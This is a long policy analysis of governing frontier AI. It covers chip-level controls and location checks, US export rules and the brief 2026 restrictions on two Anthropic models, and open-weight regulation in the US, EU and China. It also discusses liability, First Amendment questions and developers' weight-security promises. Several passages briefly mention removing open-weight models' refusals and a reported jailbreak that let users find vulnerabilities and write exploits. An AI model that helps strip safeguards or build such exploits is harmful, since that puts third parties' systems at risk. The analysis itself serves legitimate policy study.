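Rules built into CUDA or American chips would have a gap from the start, because they wouldn't cover chips made elsewhere, such as those Chinese companies are building. A country could agree by treaty to add guarantee processors to its own chips, which is partly what the FlexHEG designers have in mind, but it would have to want the restrictions. Consumer hardware is another gap, because models that fit on a gaming card tend to match the frontier models of about a year earlier.

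Controls on training also weaken with time. If better algorithms keep halving the computing needed for training about every eight months, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take an eighth as many in two years, which about 160 chips could perform in three months. Regulators would have to keep lowering their threshold to cover models of the same ability, and each reduction would affect more users who aren't working on frontier models.

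### How close is any of this to working?

No manufacturer seems to offer a complete FlexHEG device. Petrie and Aarne wanted one ready for large-scale use by 2027 because companies planned to build huge data centres between 2025 and 2030 and might use the same hardware for years afterwards. At the end of 2026, that target looks very difficult to meet with redesigned chips.

They describe faster routes. A separate device could plug into a spare server slot, or a modified network card could do the guarantee processor's job. Other companies could add such parts without waiting for Nvidia to redesign its chips, though an attacker might find them easier to disconnect. Software is the quickest option. The start-ups Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are using TEEs to produce trustworthy records of how a model was trained. But software and firmware depend on the machine's existing security, and cheap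 physical attacks have defeated some of it.

Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% if leaders strongly supported the scheme. For a $10 billion data centre, that is $100–200 million, $500 million and $2 billion. These figures are limits the designers have set themselves, not estimates of what the device would cost.

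Location checks are much further along. In December 2025, Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) described software that could indicate which country a chip was in, using the chip's confidential computing features. Customers could choose whether to install it. The software became part of Fleet Intelligence, a free tool that also monitors the condition of a customer's GPUs.

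Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips, to use the tool if they are outside the United States. The tool lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips to US export officials, and it covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Voltgrid News reported that Nvidia hadn't given a starting date or said what would happen to customers that refused. It also reported that Nvidia supports signed self-reporting by chips only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin models, so older chips can't provide the same proof.

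Nvidia has been much less willing to discuss remote control. In August 2025 it said its products had no backdoors that would allow remote access or control, and that there was "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", as the Taipei Times (2025) reported. Tom's Hardware reports that the company also denied Chinese claims that its GPUs contained kill switches or active tracking hardware. It acknowledged that it could estimate a GPU's location from the delay in messages to its servers. This is consistent with its denials, because measuring a delay doesn't let anyone turn the chip off.

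### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, the US bill against chip smuggling, comes closest to requiring on-chip controls. The House committee's version covers advanced chips exported to foreign countries or moved between or within them. It doesn't regulate which models those chips run, and its main requirement doesn't apply to chips that never leave the United States.

The Commerce Department could accept periodic inspections instead of location signals, but Rehman objects that inspections may be predictable, giving smugglers time to move the evidence. The bill, as quoted in the same post, would give Commerce one year after enactment to require a first set of mechanisms, using whatever was feasible at the time, and to set up a system for reporting chips that might have been diverted or tampered with. The original bill of May 2025 allowed 180 days for each.

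Stronger mechanisms could take much longer. Commerce would have two years to assess them and another two to decide whether to require them. If the bill became law in December 2026 on those terms, Commerce might not require better hardware until December 2030, and it could decide not to require it at all.

In public, the chip industry has questioned whether tracking is practical. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course the company could track its chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises his interview with MIT Technology Review,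 adds that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to a request for comment. Foster's account is plausible because Nvidia now plans to require a form of location check itself, through Fleet Intelligence.

The bill gained support after a scandal about the personal conduct of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his alleged links to Chinese intelligence through a former technology executive. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the package of chip bills that includes it, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Five days later, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the text contains new requirements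 for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote that week. They don't say how closely the wording follows the committee's version.

The defence bill would also make Commerce require a licence for remote access to AI chips. This would cover banned customers who use a chip over the internet, which a location check can't detect because the chip stays where it is allowed to be.

Foster wants to go further, and plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The licence would have to be verified before the chip could connect. Reuters had reported an earlier version of his plan, which would have stopped chips from starting up if they weren't properly licensed under export controls. Under either version, a chip's location could be used as a reason to disable it, rather than only being reported, but neither version would restrict which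 models the chip could run.

### Backdoors, surveillance, central control and lost sales

Nvidia's warning about backdoors has a sound technical basis. Any feature that lets an authorised person stop a chip may also let a hacker stop it, and a flaw in a shared part would affect every chip. The FlexHEG designers answer that their system would be open source, so that rival countries could inspect it for hidden controls. They would also keep the circuit that wipes or disables the chip separate from the guarantee processor, with no way to trigger it remotely.

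These are good answers to the fear of a *secret* backdoor, provided buyers can confirm that the chips they receive match the published design. The designers accept that all parties would need to monitor the supply chain to confirm this. The answers are less convincing about control that is openly part of the design. If a chip stops working unless it receives an update every three months, whoever signs the updates can stop every chip by not signing, without using the tamper circuit.

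Surveillance is another worry, because the guarantee processor can read everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. The designers say it would keep this information inside the enclosure and send out only narrow statements, such as "this training run stayed below the limit". The owner's privacy would then depend on which statements the rules allowed. A location check reveals less, and one accurate to 20 miles would tell an exporter little it doesn't already know about an honest customer.

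The designers suggest spreading the power to change rules among several governments, so that no single one could abuse it. Suppose five governments share control and any three can approve an update. This stops one or two governments from imposing a new rule, but it also lets any three block every update, including an urgent security fix. If the chips also shut down without regular updates, a diplomatic dispute could close data centres in all five countries. The study lists "irrevocably allowed workloads" among the possible rules. These could protect some uses from later interference, but nobody could restrict those uses if they turned out to be dangerous.

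False alarms could also be expensive. If the tamper response wrongly disabled 0.1% of chips each year, a company with 100,000 chips would lose 100 a year. Petrie and Aarne list rare false alarms among their requirements, but the rate would have to stay low through years of heat, vibration and ordinary repairs.

American chipmakers could also lose sales, because buyers may prefer a Chinese chip to one that an American agency can influence. Beijing attacked the American bills in July, when lawmakers moved to add three chip measures to the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The forum post raises a similar question about its own proposal, since Nvidia has little reason to restrict the models that make people want its GPUs.

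The FlexHEG study predicts that demand will come from customers who want better security for their models and from US export controls. A government might allow a sale it would otherwise block if the buyer could prove where the chips were and how it used them. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, offers some support for this, quoting Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, which sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia. He worried that new US export rules would slow business with honest customers and end up "vilifying an entire region", but said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to use it helped his customers get approval.

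## What can the law do about open-weight models?

No chip can yet distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one, so governments that want to limit the spread of open-weight models depend mostly on rules for people and companies. These rules work best before a developer publishes the weights. Afterwards, a government can still act against companies that host, sell or use the model within its borders, but it can't control private copies abroad and will seldom know about those at home.

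| Point of control | Example | Who the law can reach | Who it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | US limits on renting out advanced chips | Chip sellers and data centres that need American technology | Developers with enough chips of their own |
| Release | EU duties for developers; China's draft export licences | Developers based in the country or doing business there | Foreign developers with nothing to lose there |
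| Hosting and download | Orders to remove a model from a website | Hugging Face and cloud companies | Foreign sites, file-sharing networks, saved copies |
| Import or use | Bans on Chinese models in government or business | Public agencies, and firms that inspectors can visit | Individuals and criminals |
| After harm | Lawsuits for damages | Identifiable defendants with money | Anonymous attackers, and companies that are abroad or bankrupt |

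### Limiting the computing power

The US Commerce Department tightened its controls on computing power on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence to knowingly supply advanced chips to data centres anywhere in the world that rent significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days.

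"Significant" means more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary. The unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each calculation. An Nvidia B200 scores about 36,000, so the limit is:

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 chips

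If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, a training run of 10²⁵ operations would take about 348 days on 333 chips, or three months on 1,300. A Chinese developer that rented just under the limit could still train a large model, but frontier models would have had almost a year to improve by the time it finished. Splitting the run among several sites wouldn't obviously help, because the limit applies to linked data centres combined.

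The limit does little about models that already exist. The same 333 chips could run 37 copies of Kimi K3, and removing a model's refusals takes only a few chips. The limit also does not affect Chinese developers who have enough chips in China, whether made there or smuggled in, and American developers can still train a model and publish it.

### The export rule that left out published weights

For a time, US export controls also covered some weights directly. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a category, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. According to Miller & Chevalier (2026), another law firm, the rule sorted countries into three tiers for chips and weights. The first tier needed no licence, the second could expect approval, and the third, which included China, could expect refusal.

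The rule exempted published weights. US export regulations generally don't cover information that anyone can freely obtain, and requiring a licence for a file already on the internet would achieve nothing. The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, so each strong open release would have loosened the controls on closed models.

The rule would mainly have governed where a company could send its own weights, for example to a data centre it rented abroad. It relied on people applying for licences, so it offered no protection against theft. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. ECCN 4E091 stayed in the regulations until November 2026, when the new rule on remote access removed it, as Morrison Foerster notes.

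### Eighteen days of restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The most forceful use of export law so far was against two closed models. On 2 June 2026 the White House set up a voluntary scheme for developers to work with the government on releasing frontier models. Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that a particular export now needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) recounts press reports that a US company had warned senior officials about a way around the models' safeguards, which reportedly let users find unknown vulnerabilities and write working exploits. Anthropic called the weaknesses minor and said other models had them too.

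The letter required a licence before any foreign person could access Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. This applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, because US export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*), so it switched both models off for everyone, even Americans.

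On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The government approved the use of Mythos 5 by a group of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. On the same day, another developer released its new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, according to an Anthropic announcement reported in Digital Journal's *US govt lifts restrictions on powerful AI models, Anthropic says* (2026).

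Commerce had sent is-informed letters before, but never one covering every foreigner in the world. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that earlier letters usually dealt with chips or chipmaking equipment for particular customers in China.

Mayer Brown identifies several weak points in the legal case. Export law defines controlled "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter didn't name the item. Commerce had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that Commerce didn't already have it. The letter also relied on a rule about foreign military intelligence that applies only to specific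 countries, such as China and Russia.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The government withdrew the restrictions so quickly that the case may never settle these questions. The order stopped people from using the models, but it also cut off American defenders' access for at least two weeks.

### Why the same order can't stop a downloadable model

Anthropic could obey the order because every request went through systems it controlled, but Z.ai has no such control over a copy of GLM-5.3 on someone else's computer. At one gigabit per second, Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes take about three and a half hours to download. One such connection could have carried about 125 copies of the model during the 18 days of the order.

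The law also makes open-weight models hard to restrict, because US export regulations generally stop applying to weights once they are published, and a model that a Chinese company publishes from China isn't an American export.

Commerce might have more success restricting an open-weight model that an American developer has finished but not yet published. Refusing a licence at that stage could keep the weights private, but Commerce's authority to do so is uncertain because the regulations let people remove most unclassified information from their scope by publishing it. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if applied at the right chokepoints. The supply of training chips is a more promising chokepoint than the published weights.

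### Sanctions, hosting rules and bans on Chinese models

The dispute over Chinese models intensified in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) describes K3 as a cheap model with strong coding skills and few guardrails that delighted technologists and alarmed national security officials. Anthropic and Nvidia both opposed a blanket ban, but in September US agencies made accusations of distillation, which gave supporters of sanctions another argument.

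No general federal ban seems to have taken effect by early December. In November, Meyers (2026) was still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

**Sanctions** target the company. The Commerce Department put Z.ai on its Entity List in January 2025, so suppliers need a licence to send it American technology. The listing doesn't stop the company from releasing its own models, and Z.ai has since published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The Treasury could go further and forbid Americans to do business with Z.ai, including paying for its hosted service.

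Even that might not cover a free download. The emergency-powers law behind most US sanctions exempts "information or informational materials", and it is unclear whether model weights would qualify. In 2020, federal judges relied partly on this exemption to block the first attempt to ban TikTok. Congress could avoid the problem by passing a new law, as it did for TikTok in 2024. The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law in January 2025.

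**Hosting rules** would require websites to remove certain models or make the websites liable for harm the models cause. The main target would be Hugging Face, which has its headquarters in New York. But Alibaba runs a similar site, ModelScope, which American regulators can't easily reach, and people can also share files directly. Section 230 protects American websites from much of the liability for what their users post, so Congress might have to change it before anyone could hold a host responsible for weights. Cloud companies that sell access to a Chinese model are easier to regulate, since they have offices, customers and records to inspect.

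**Bans on use** are easiest to enforce inside government. Several US states barred DeepSeek from official devices in 2025. The government could extend such a ban to contractors and regulated industries, but it would have to decide what counts as a Chinese model, including whether a version of Kimi K3 that an American company fine-tunes and sells under its own name would qualify. Tests of a model's origin could help if inspectors could reach the model, but nobody will inspect millions of home computers. In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a much broader bill that would have prohibited importing AI technology developed in China. It has not become law.

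Another proposal would restrict open releases by American developers. An August article in Just Security criticised it as more of the same coercive economic policy, arguing that export controls can delay competitors but do not produce scientific breakthroughs. Such a restriction would be much easier to enforce than a ban on Chinese models, because American courts have jurisdiction over the developers, but it would do less to limit what is available, because the best American open-weight model is weaker than the best Chinese one.

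### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model. If the regulator wrongly approves a closed model, it can order the developer to switch it off, but it cannot undo the release of an open-weight model. A sensible regulator would therefore test an open-weight model with its safeguards removed and demand a wider margin of safety.

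Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. That gives developers more freedom but may leave them unsure what would cause the government to block a release.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could examine an open-weight model while its developer could still change it. The draft would also make developers liable for a model's unintended actions against third parties. Liability is fairly simple to assign when the developer runs the model. But if someone else has downloaded it, removed its safeguards and connected it to hacking tools, a court would have to decide how much of the resulting harm the developer was responsible for.

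None of the bills would give an American regulator direct control over a developer in Beijing that has no American business.

### Europe's duties and exemptions

The EU's AI Act places duties on anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever they are based. It doesn't ban open-weight models, and it exempts open-source models from some of these duties.

| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Open-source model with "systemic risk" |
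|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documents for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy and public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk testing, incident reports and cybersecurity | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |

To qualify as open source under the EU AI Act, a model needs a licence that lets people use, change and share it, and its developer must publish the weights and information about its architecture and use. The developer doesn't have to publish the training data, so the Act's definition is looser than the one many software developers use. In guidelines issued in July 2025, the European Commission said that a developer can't claim the open-source exemption if it charges for the model, or if the licence allows only research or limits the number of users.

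The Act presumes systemic risk above its threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, which misses some important models. DeepSeek reported training V3, the basis for R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active for each one. The usual rule of thumb gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is only a third of the threshold. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk because of its abilities or number of users, but it must decide model by model.

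Under the same guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider with duties of their own if the modification takes more than a third of the original training computation. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Removing GLM-5.3's refusals would take less than 1/700,000 of that. The threshold exempts hobbyists from rules meant for large companies, along with people who remove a model's safeguards. Other laws would still apply to any crime they committed with the modified model.

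The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model. Such an order could remove the model from official download pages and European products, but not delete copies that people have already downloaded. The threat of fines and withdrawal works best against companies that want European customers. For these companies, the Act's main value is that it requires risk testing, which must happen before publication if the results are to affect the decision to release the model.

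### China's draft licences

China's government has the most power over Chinese open-weight models, but its existing rules mainly concern services. Under interim measures from 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in China must control what it produces, and services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment. The measures don't apply to a company that develops a model but doesn't offer it to the public in China, so they do little to restrict foreigners who download one.

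In July 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had talked with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. According to The Wire China (2026), the options went as far as barring the public release of those models. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, see the government moving towards a three-level system. Developers could freely publish models with basic abilities, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China.

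On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which translates parts of the draft, says that a large model would need an export licence if it met any one of these conditions:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- it ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export

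Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is over the size limit. GLM-5.3, with about 750 billion, is well under it but might qualify through its ranking. A ranking condition keeps up with progress better than a fixed size limit, but it gives developers a reason to avoid scoring too high on public tests.

The controls wouldn't apply to weights that are already public, so they wouldn't affect Kimi K3. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls also exclude access through APIs, websites and apps. New open-source releases would need a licence, but Token Runner says they could get one automatically. The draft would ban some exports, including models trained on what China classifies as "core data" and, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), AI agents that serve national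 defence.

An automatic licence is a small obstacle, but it could become a larger one if the government stopped granting it automatically. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* described the draft as a possible shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open-weight models. So far the shift is modest. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before exporting any technology on the draft list. A week after that requirement began, the Chinese developer MiniMax said it had registered to release some of its models openly. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, while the draft was still open for public comment.

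There is also reason to be cautious about predicting a crackdown. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that people have expected one since DeepSeek's success in January 2025, yet the open releases have continued. Cheung and Wang argue that China benefits from open weights because they help make up for a shortage of computing power and give Chinese chipmakers a model to design for. The case for allowing open releases would weaken if Chinese models became good enough to sell at high prices, or if officials decided that the models' hacking abilities threatened China too. AsiaOne reports that the ministry gave this hacking threat as a reason for the draft, citing AI systems that can write and modify malicious software by themselves.

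### Who pays for the damage?

Liability law lets people harmed by a model sue for compensation. They could sue the attacker, whoever altered the model, the website that hosted it or the original developer. The attacker is the most obviously responsible but often the hardest to find. Someone suing the developer has to show that publishing the weights was careless and that this caused the harm, even though someone else chose to commit the crime. The developer would argue that the attacker could have used another model, so courts might have to assess the marginal risk of releasing this one.

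The threat of lawsuits could make a developer more careful before publishing a model. But the effect is weak when the possible damage exceeds the company's assets. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in harm. The expected harm is $10 million, but a start-up with $50 million in assets can lose at most $50 million, so its expected loss is only $500,000, which gives it a twentieth of the incentive it should have. Compulsory insurance could correct this if insurers could price the risk. A Chinese company with no assets abroad might ignore a foreign judgment.

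The EU's new product liability directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who shares a model is probably exempt, while a company that builds the model into a commercial product can be liable for defects in it. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a developer that gives away weights to attract customers for its paid service.

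A **safe harbour** protects those who take specified precautions from lawsuits. Under American copyright law, for example, websites generally avoid damages for their users' copying if they remove infringing files after a complaint. A similar rule for weights could protect Hugging Face as long as it promptly removed models on an official list. It wouldn't have to judge for itself whether each model was dangerous.

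The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would give some legal protection to companies that publish details of how their models work. It was aimed at AI tools for professionals such as doctors and lawyers. A version for open-weight models could protect developers that filter dangerous material from the training data, test the model after a serious attempt to remove its safeguards, and give defenders early access. This would reward careful developers without banning anyone from publishing a model. But a weak list of precautions could protect companies that did the paperwork and still released a dangerous model.

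Researchers need protection because probing a company's model can break its terms of service. Longpre and other researchers proposed in 2024 that AI companies promise not to sue or suspend people who test their models in good faith. Open weights reduce this problem because a company can't cut off a researcher's access to a private copy.

### Are weights speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and courts are especially suspicious of laws that make people get permission before they publish. A law requiring a licence to release model weights might be treated this way.

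The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that his source code was speech and that the licensing system was unconstitutional, partly because officials had too much discretion and faced no firm deadline. However, the court withdrew that decision to hear the case again, and the government relaxed its rules before a final ruling. In 2000 a different appeals court also held that source code is protected speech, because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but it didn't decide whether the export rules were lawful.

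In a third case, in 2001, an appeals court went the other way and upheld an order for a magazine to remove the program for unlocking DVDs from its website. The court accepted that the code was speech, but found that the order targeted what the program did on a computer and not any idea it expressed.

The DVD case seems closest to model weights. A programmer can learn from reading source code, but nobody reads a model's weights that way, and most people download them to run the model. However, researchers do publish and compare weights as part of their scientific work. If a court treated weights as speech that also has a function, it would probably ask whether the restriction served an important purpose and went no further than necessary. A narrow rule about models with proven hacking ability would have a better chance of being upheld than a ban on every model above a certain size.

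Chinese companies operating abroad can't claim First Amendment rights, but Americans who want to use their models might be able to. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office before it would deliver foreign communist propaganda. The ruling supports a right to receive ideas from abroad, but that right would help American users only if weights counted as speech.

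*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) proposes that Congress build First Amendment protections into any licensing system without waiting for the courts to decide whether weights are speech. This is a sensible precaution, because a court could otherwise strike down the whole system when the government needed it.

The Supreme Court described what such protections might look like in another 1965 case, about film censorship. The censor had to decide within a short, fixed time, go to court to stop a film, and prove that the law didn't protect it. A licence for weights could work the same way. The regulator might have 30 days to test a model, after which the developer could publish the weights unless the regulator persuaded a judge to block publication. The letter to Anthropic was nothing like this, since the government initially kept it private and left Anthropic's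 customer to start the court case. Such a licence would be difficult to run because a judge would have to assess a model's hacking or biological abilities quickly, probably using evidence too dangerous to make public.

### Where the users would go

Critics of restrictions argue that people who can no longer get a model from a well-known company will get it from a supplier that nobody monitors. Suppose 100 people a month try to misuse a Chinese model through American cloud companies.

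| Policy | Give up or blocked | Continue |
|---|---|---|
| The companies don't screen customers | 0 | 100 |
| The government bans the companies from offering the model | 20 | 80 |
| The companies screen customers well | 30 | 70 |

With these numbers, a ban is better than doing nothing but worse than good screening. The critics' argument therefore depends on whether the visible suppliers watch for misuse. When Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build attacks on Firefox, none of the companies serving the model intervened. A law requiring hosting companies to check customers and investigate suspicious use would fix that without taking the model away from everyone else, though determined attackers could still run a private copy.

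Restricting a model in one country also doesn't stop other countries from adopting it. A September article in Lawfare compares Chinese open-weight models with the subsidised telecoms equipment that China sold to developing countries, which later struggled to do without their supplier. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority so that it doesn't cede this area to China. Better American models would give people a reason to switch voluntarily. But they would also add to the supply of capable weights, and nobody yet knows how to make their safeguards last.

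On 3 December, the best American open-weight model was 84 days further behind the closed frontier than the best Chinese one. As long as that gap lasts, a ban on Chinese models would set law-abiding American users back by about 12 weeks, but people willing to break the law could keep using the better model.

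## What makes developers secure their weights?

Developers have good commercial reasons to protect their weights, but the public has stronger reasons to want them protected. A developer can lose its lead if its weights are stolen, but most of the harm from misuse of the stolen model falls on other people. Strong security also slows research, which can put a developer behind its competitors. Several companies have promised more security than their financial interests require, but they increasingly make those promises depend on what competitors do. California and the European Union now impose legal duties as well, though only the EU's fines are large enough to matter to a big developer.

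### Why a developer would spend too little

A developer that looks only at its own finances will adopt a security measure if:

fall in the chance of theft × developer's own loss > cost of the measure

For society as a whole, the measure is worthwhile if:

fall in the chance of theft × (developer's own loss + harm to others) > cost of the measure

Suppose a measure costs $500 million a year, mostly through slower research, and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 10% to 5%. A theft would cost the developer $4 billion and everyone else $16 billion. The measure saves the developer an expected $200 million a year, so the company loses $300 million a year by adopting it. But it saves society as a whole an expected $1 billion a year, twice what it costs. These numbers are invented, but there is a similar gap between the developer's savings and society's whenever the harm to others is large.

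A developer's own loss also depends on who steals the model. The developer loses customers if a competitor sells the stolen model, but not if an intelligence agency quietly uses it for hacking, and in that case the developer may never discover the theft. Developers therefore have the least commercial incentive to defend against states, which are also the most expensive attackers to stop.

Competition can push companies toward or away from securing their weights. A company that skips a slow security measure gains time on its rivals. But *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes an opposite force, the "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then take more interest in the practice. This probably works less well for weight security than for more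 visible practices, because recruits and customers can't easily tell how well a company guards its weights.

Some people argue that weak security has advantages. Companies might hesitate to spend $100 billion training a model that a rival could steal, and a government that could inspect a stolen copy might be less afraid of what a foreign lab was building. But the thief would also get a model without safeguards, and might be able to sabotage the original. If governments could agree on inspections, these would provide the same reassurance with much less danger.

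### What the leading developers promise

Most large developers publish a safety framework that links a model's abilities to the protection it needs. Companies revise these frameworks often. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, and the table gives the date of each.

| Developer | Attacker or security level | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Criminals, corporate spies, some insiders, untargeted state attacks | Would pause training if it couldn't meet the standard |
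| Anthropic, July 2026 | Keeps those protections; recommends about SL4 for the most dangerous models | Doesn't promise to reach SL4 alone |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | SL2 to SL4, depending on the model's abilities | Says security is worth much less if other developers don't match it |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Lists types of control, without a RAND level | May lower its requirements if a rival releases a risky model without similar safeguards |
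| Meta, February 2025 | Hacking and theft in general | For the most dangerous models, as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable |
| xAI, August 2025 | A "motivated non-state actor" | None as specific as the others |

No company in the table unconditionally promises to stop the most capable states. Anthropic's promise has weakened most clearly, because the company turned a requirement into a recommendation. OpenAI's 2025 revision also made its safeguards more dependent on what a rival does, although OpenAI said it would announce any reduction and remain more protective than that rival. xAI moved in the other direction during 2025, from describing security it intended to build in its February draft to claiming by August that it had built it.

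Chinese developers that publish their weights have made some promises about models they haven't released. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, and MiniMax joined later. Signatories agreed to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights" by investing in cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders. In December 2024, DeepSeek signed a Chinese industry pledge that covers infrastructure security in general terms. Neither pledge sets a security level or a penalty.

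These promises matter even for a company that plans to publish its weights. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, and a theft during that time would have given the thief an early copy without the improvements.

### Which attackers Anthropic left out

Anthropic's promises are the easiest to follow because it publishes old versions of them and explains the changes. It adopted its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new controls. The company had expected to need 5–10% of its employees in security and related work, and it reported 5.2%.

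Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) excludes determined state attackers and about ten other groups with state-level resources. It also excludes "sophisticated insiders", defined as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process model weights. Anthropic added the exclusion for sophisticated insiders on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. The previous version excluded only those insiders who were highly sophisticated and worked for a state.

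The company said the main danger at this level was many people using a model without safeguards, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from a theft. It also argued that few employees could steal the weights. Neither reason is very convincing, because one employee who posted the weights online would give everyone a copy without safeguards. Meta's LLaMA spread in much the same way after a single leak.

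The 2025 policy did set strict consequences for falling short on security. If a model needed ASL-3 security and Anthropic couldn't provide it, the company would first try temporary measures that gave the same protection, such as an isolated network. If those failed, it would delete the weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable as that one until ASL-3 security was in place.

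### Do a cloud company's staff count as insiders?

In November 2025 a critic argued publicly that Anthropic was breaking its promise. The policy covered "corporate espionage teams", and Claude's weights were running in many Amazon and Google data centres. The critic argued that if a senior executive at either company approved a theft, its team could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines, making it feasible to steal the weights, so Anthropic wasn't protected against every team it had listed. Anthropic had also just announced that Claude would run in Microsoft's data centres.

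The critic didn't think such a theft was likely, and gave about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider it worth attempting in the next year. The critic mainly objected that the practice didn't match the promise.

Anthropic's deputy security chief replied that ASL-3 protections applied in every cloud environment. Another employee said the scenario fell outside the policy because cloud company staff with authorised access counted as insiders. The critic objected that the definition of insiders covered access to *systems* that process weights, so the policy might exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people instead of the 50 to 100 a reader would expect. The employee had understood the definition to mean authorised access to the weights themselves, didn't know why the wording was different, and offered to push for a clarification.

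The critic's reading fits the text better. The policy's list of attackers mentions "internal employees", and the exclusion is a footnote to those words. The policy deals separately with outside companies that host the models. Under Anthropic's ASL-3 report, those companies must provide equivalent protection, including audit logs and approval from more than one person.

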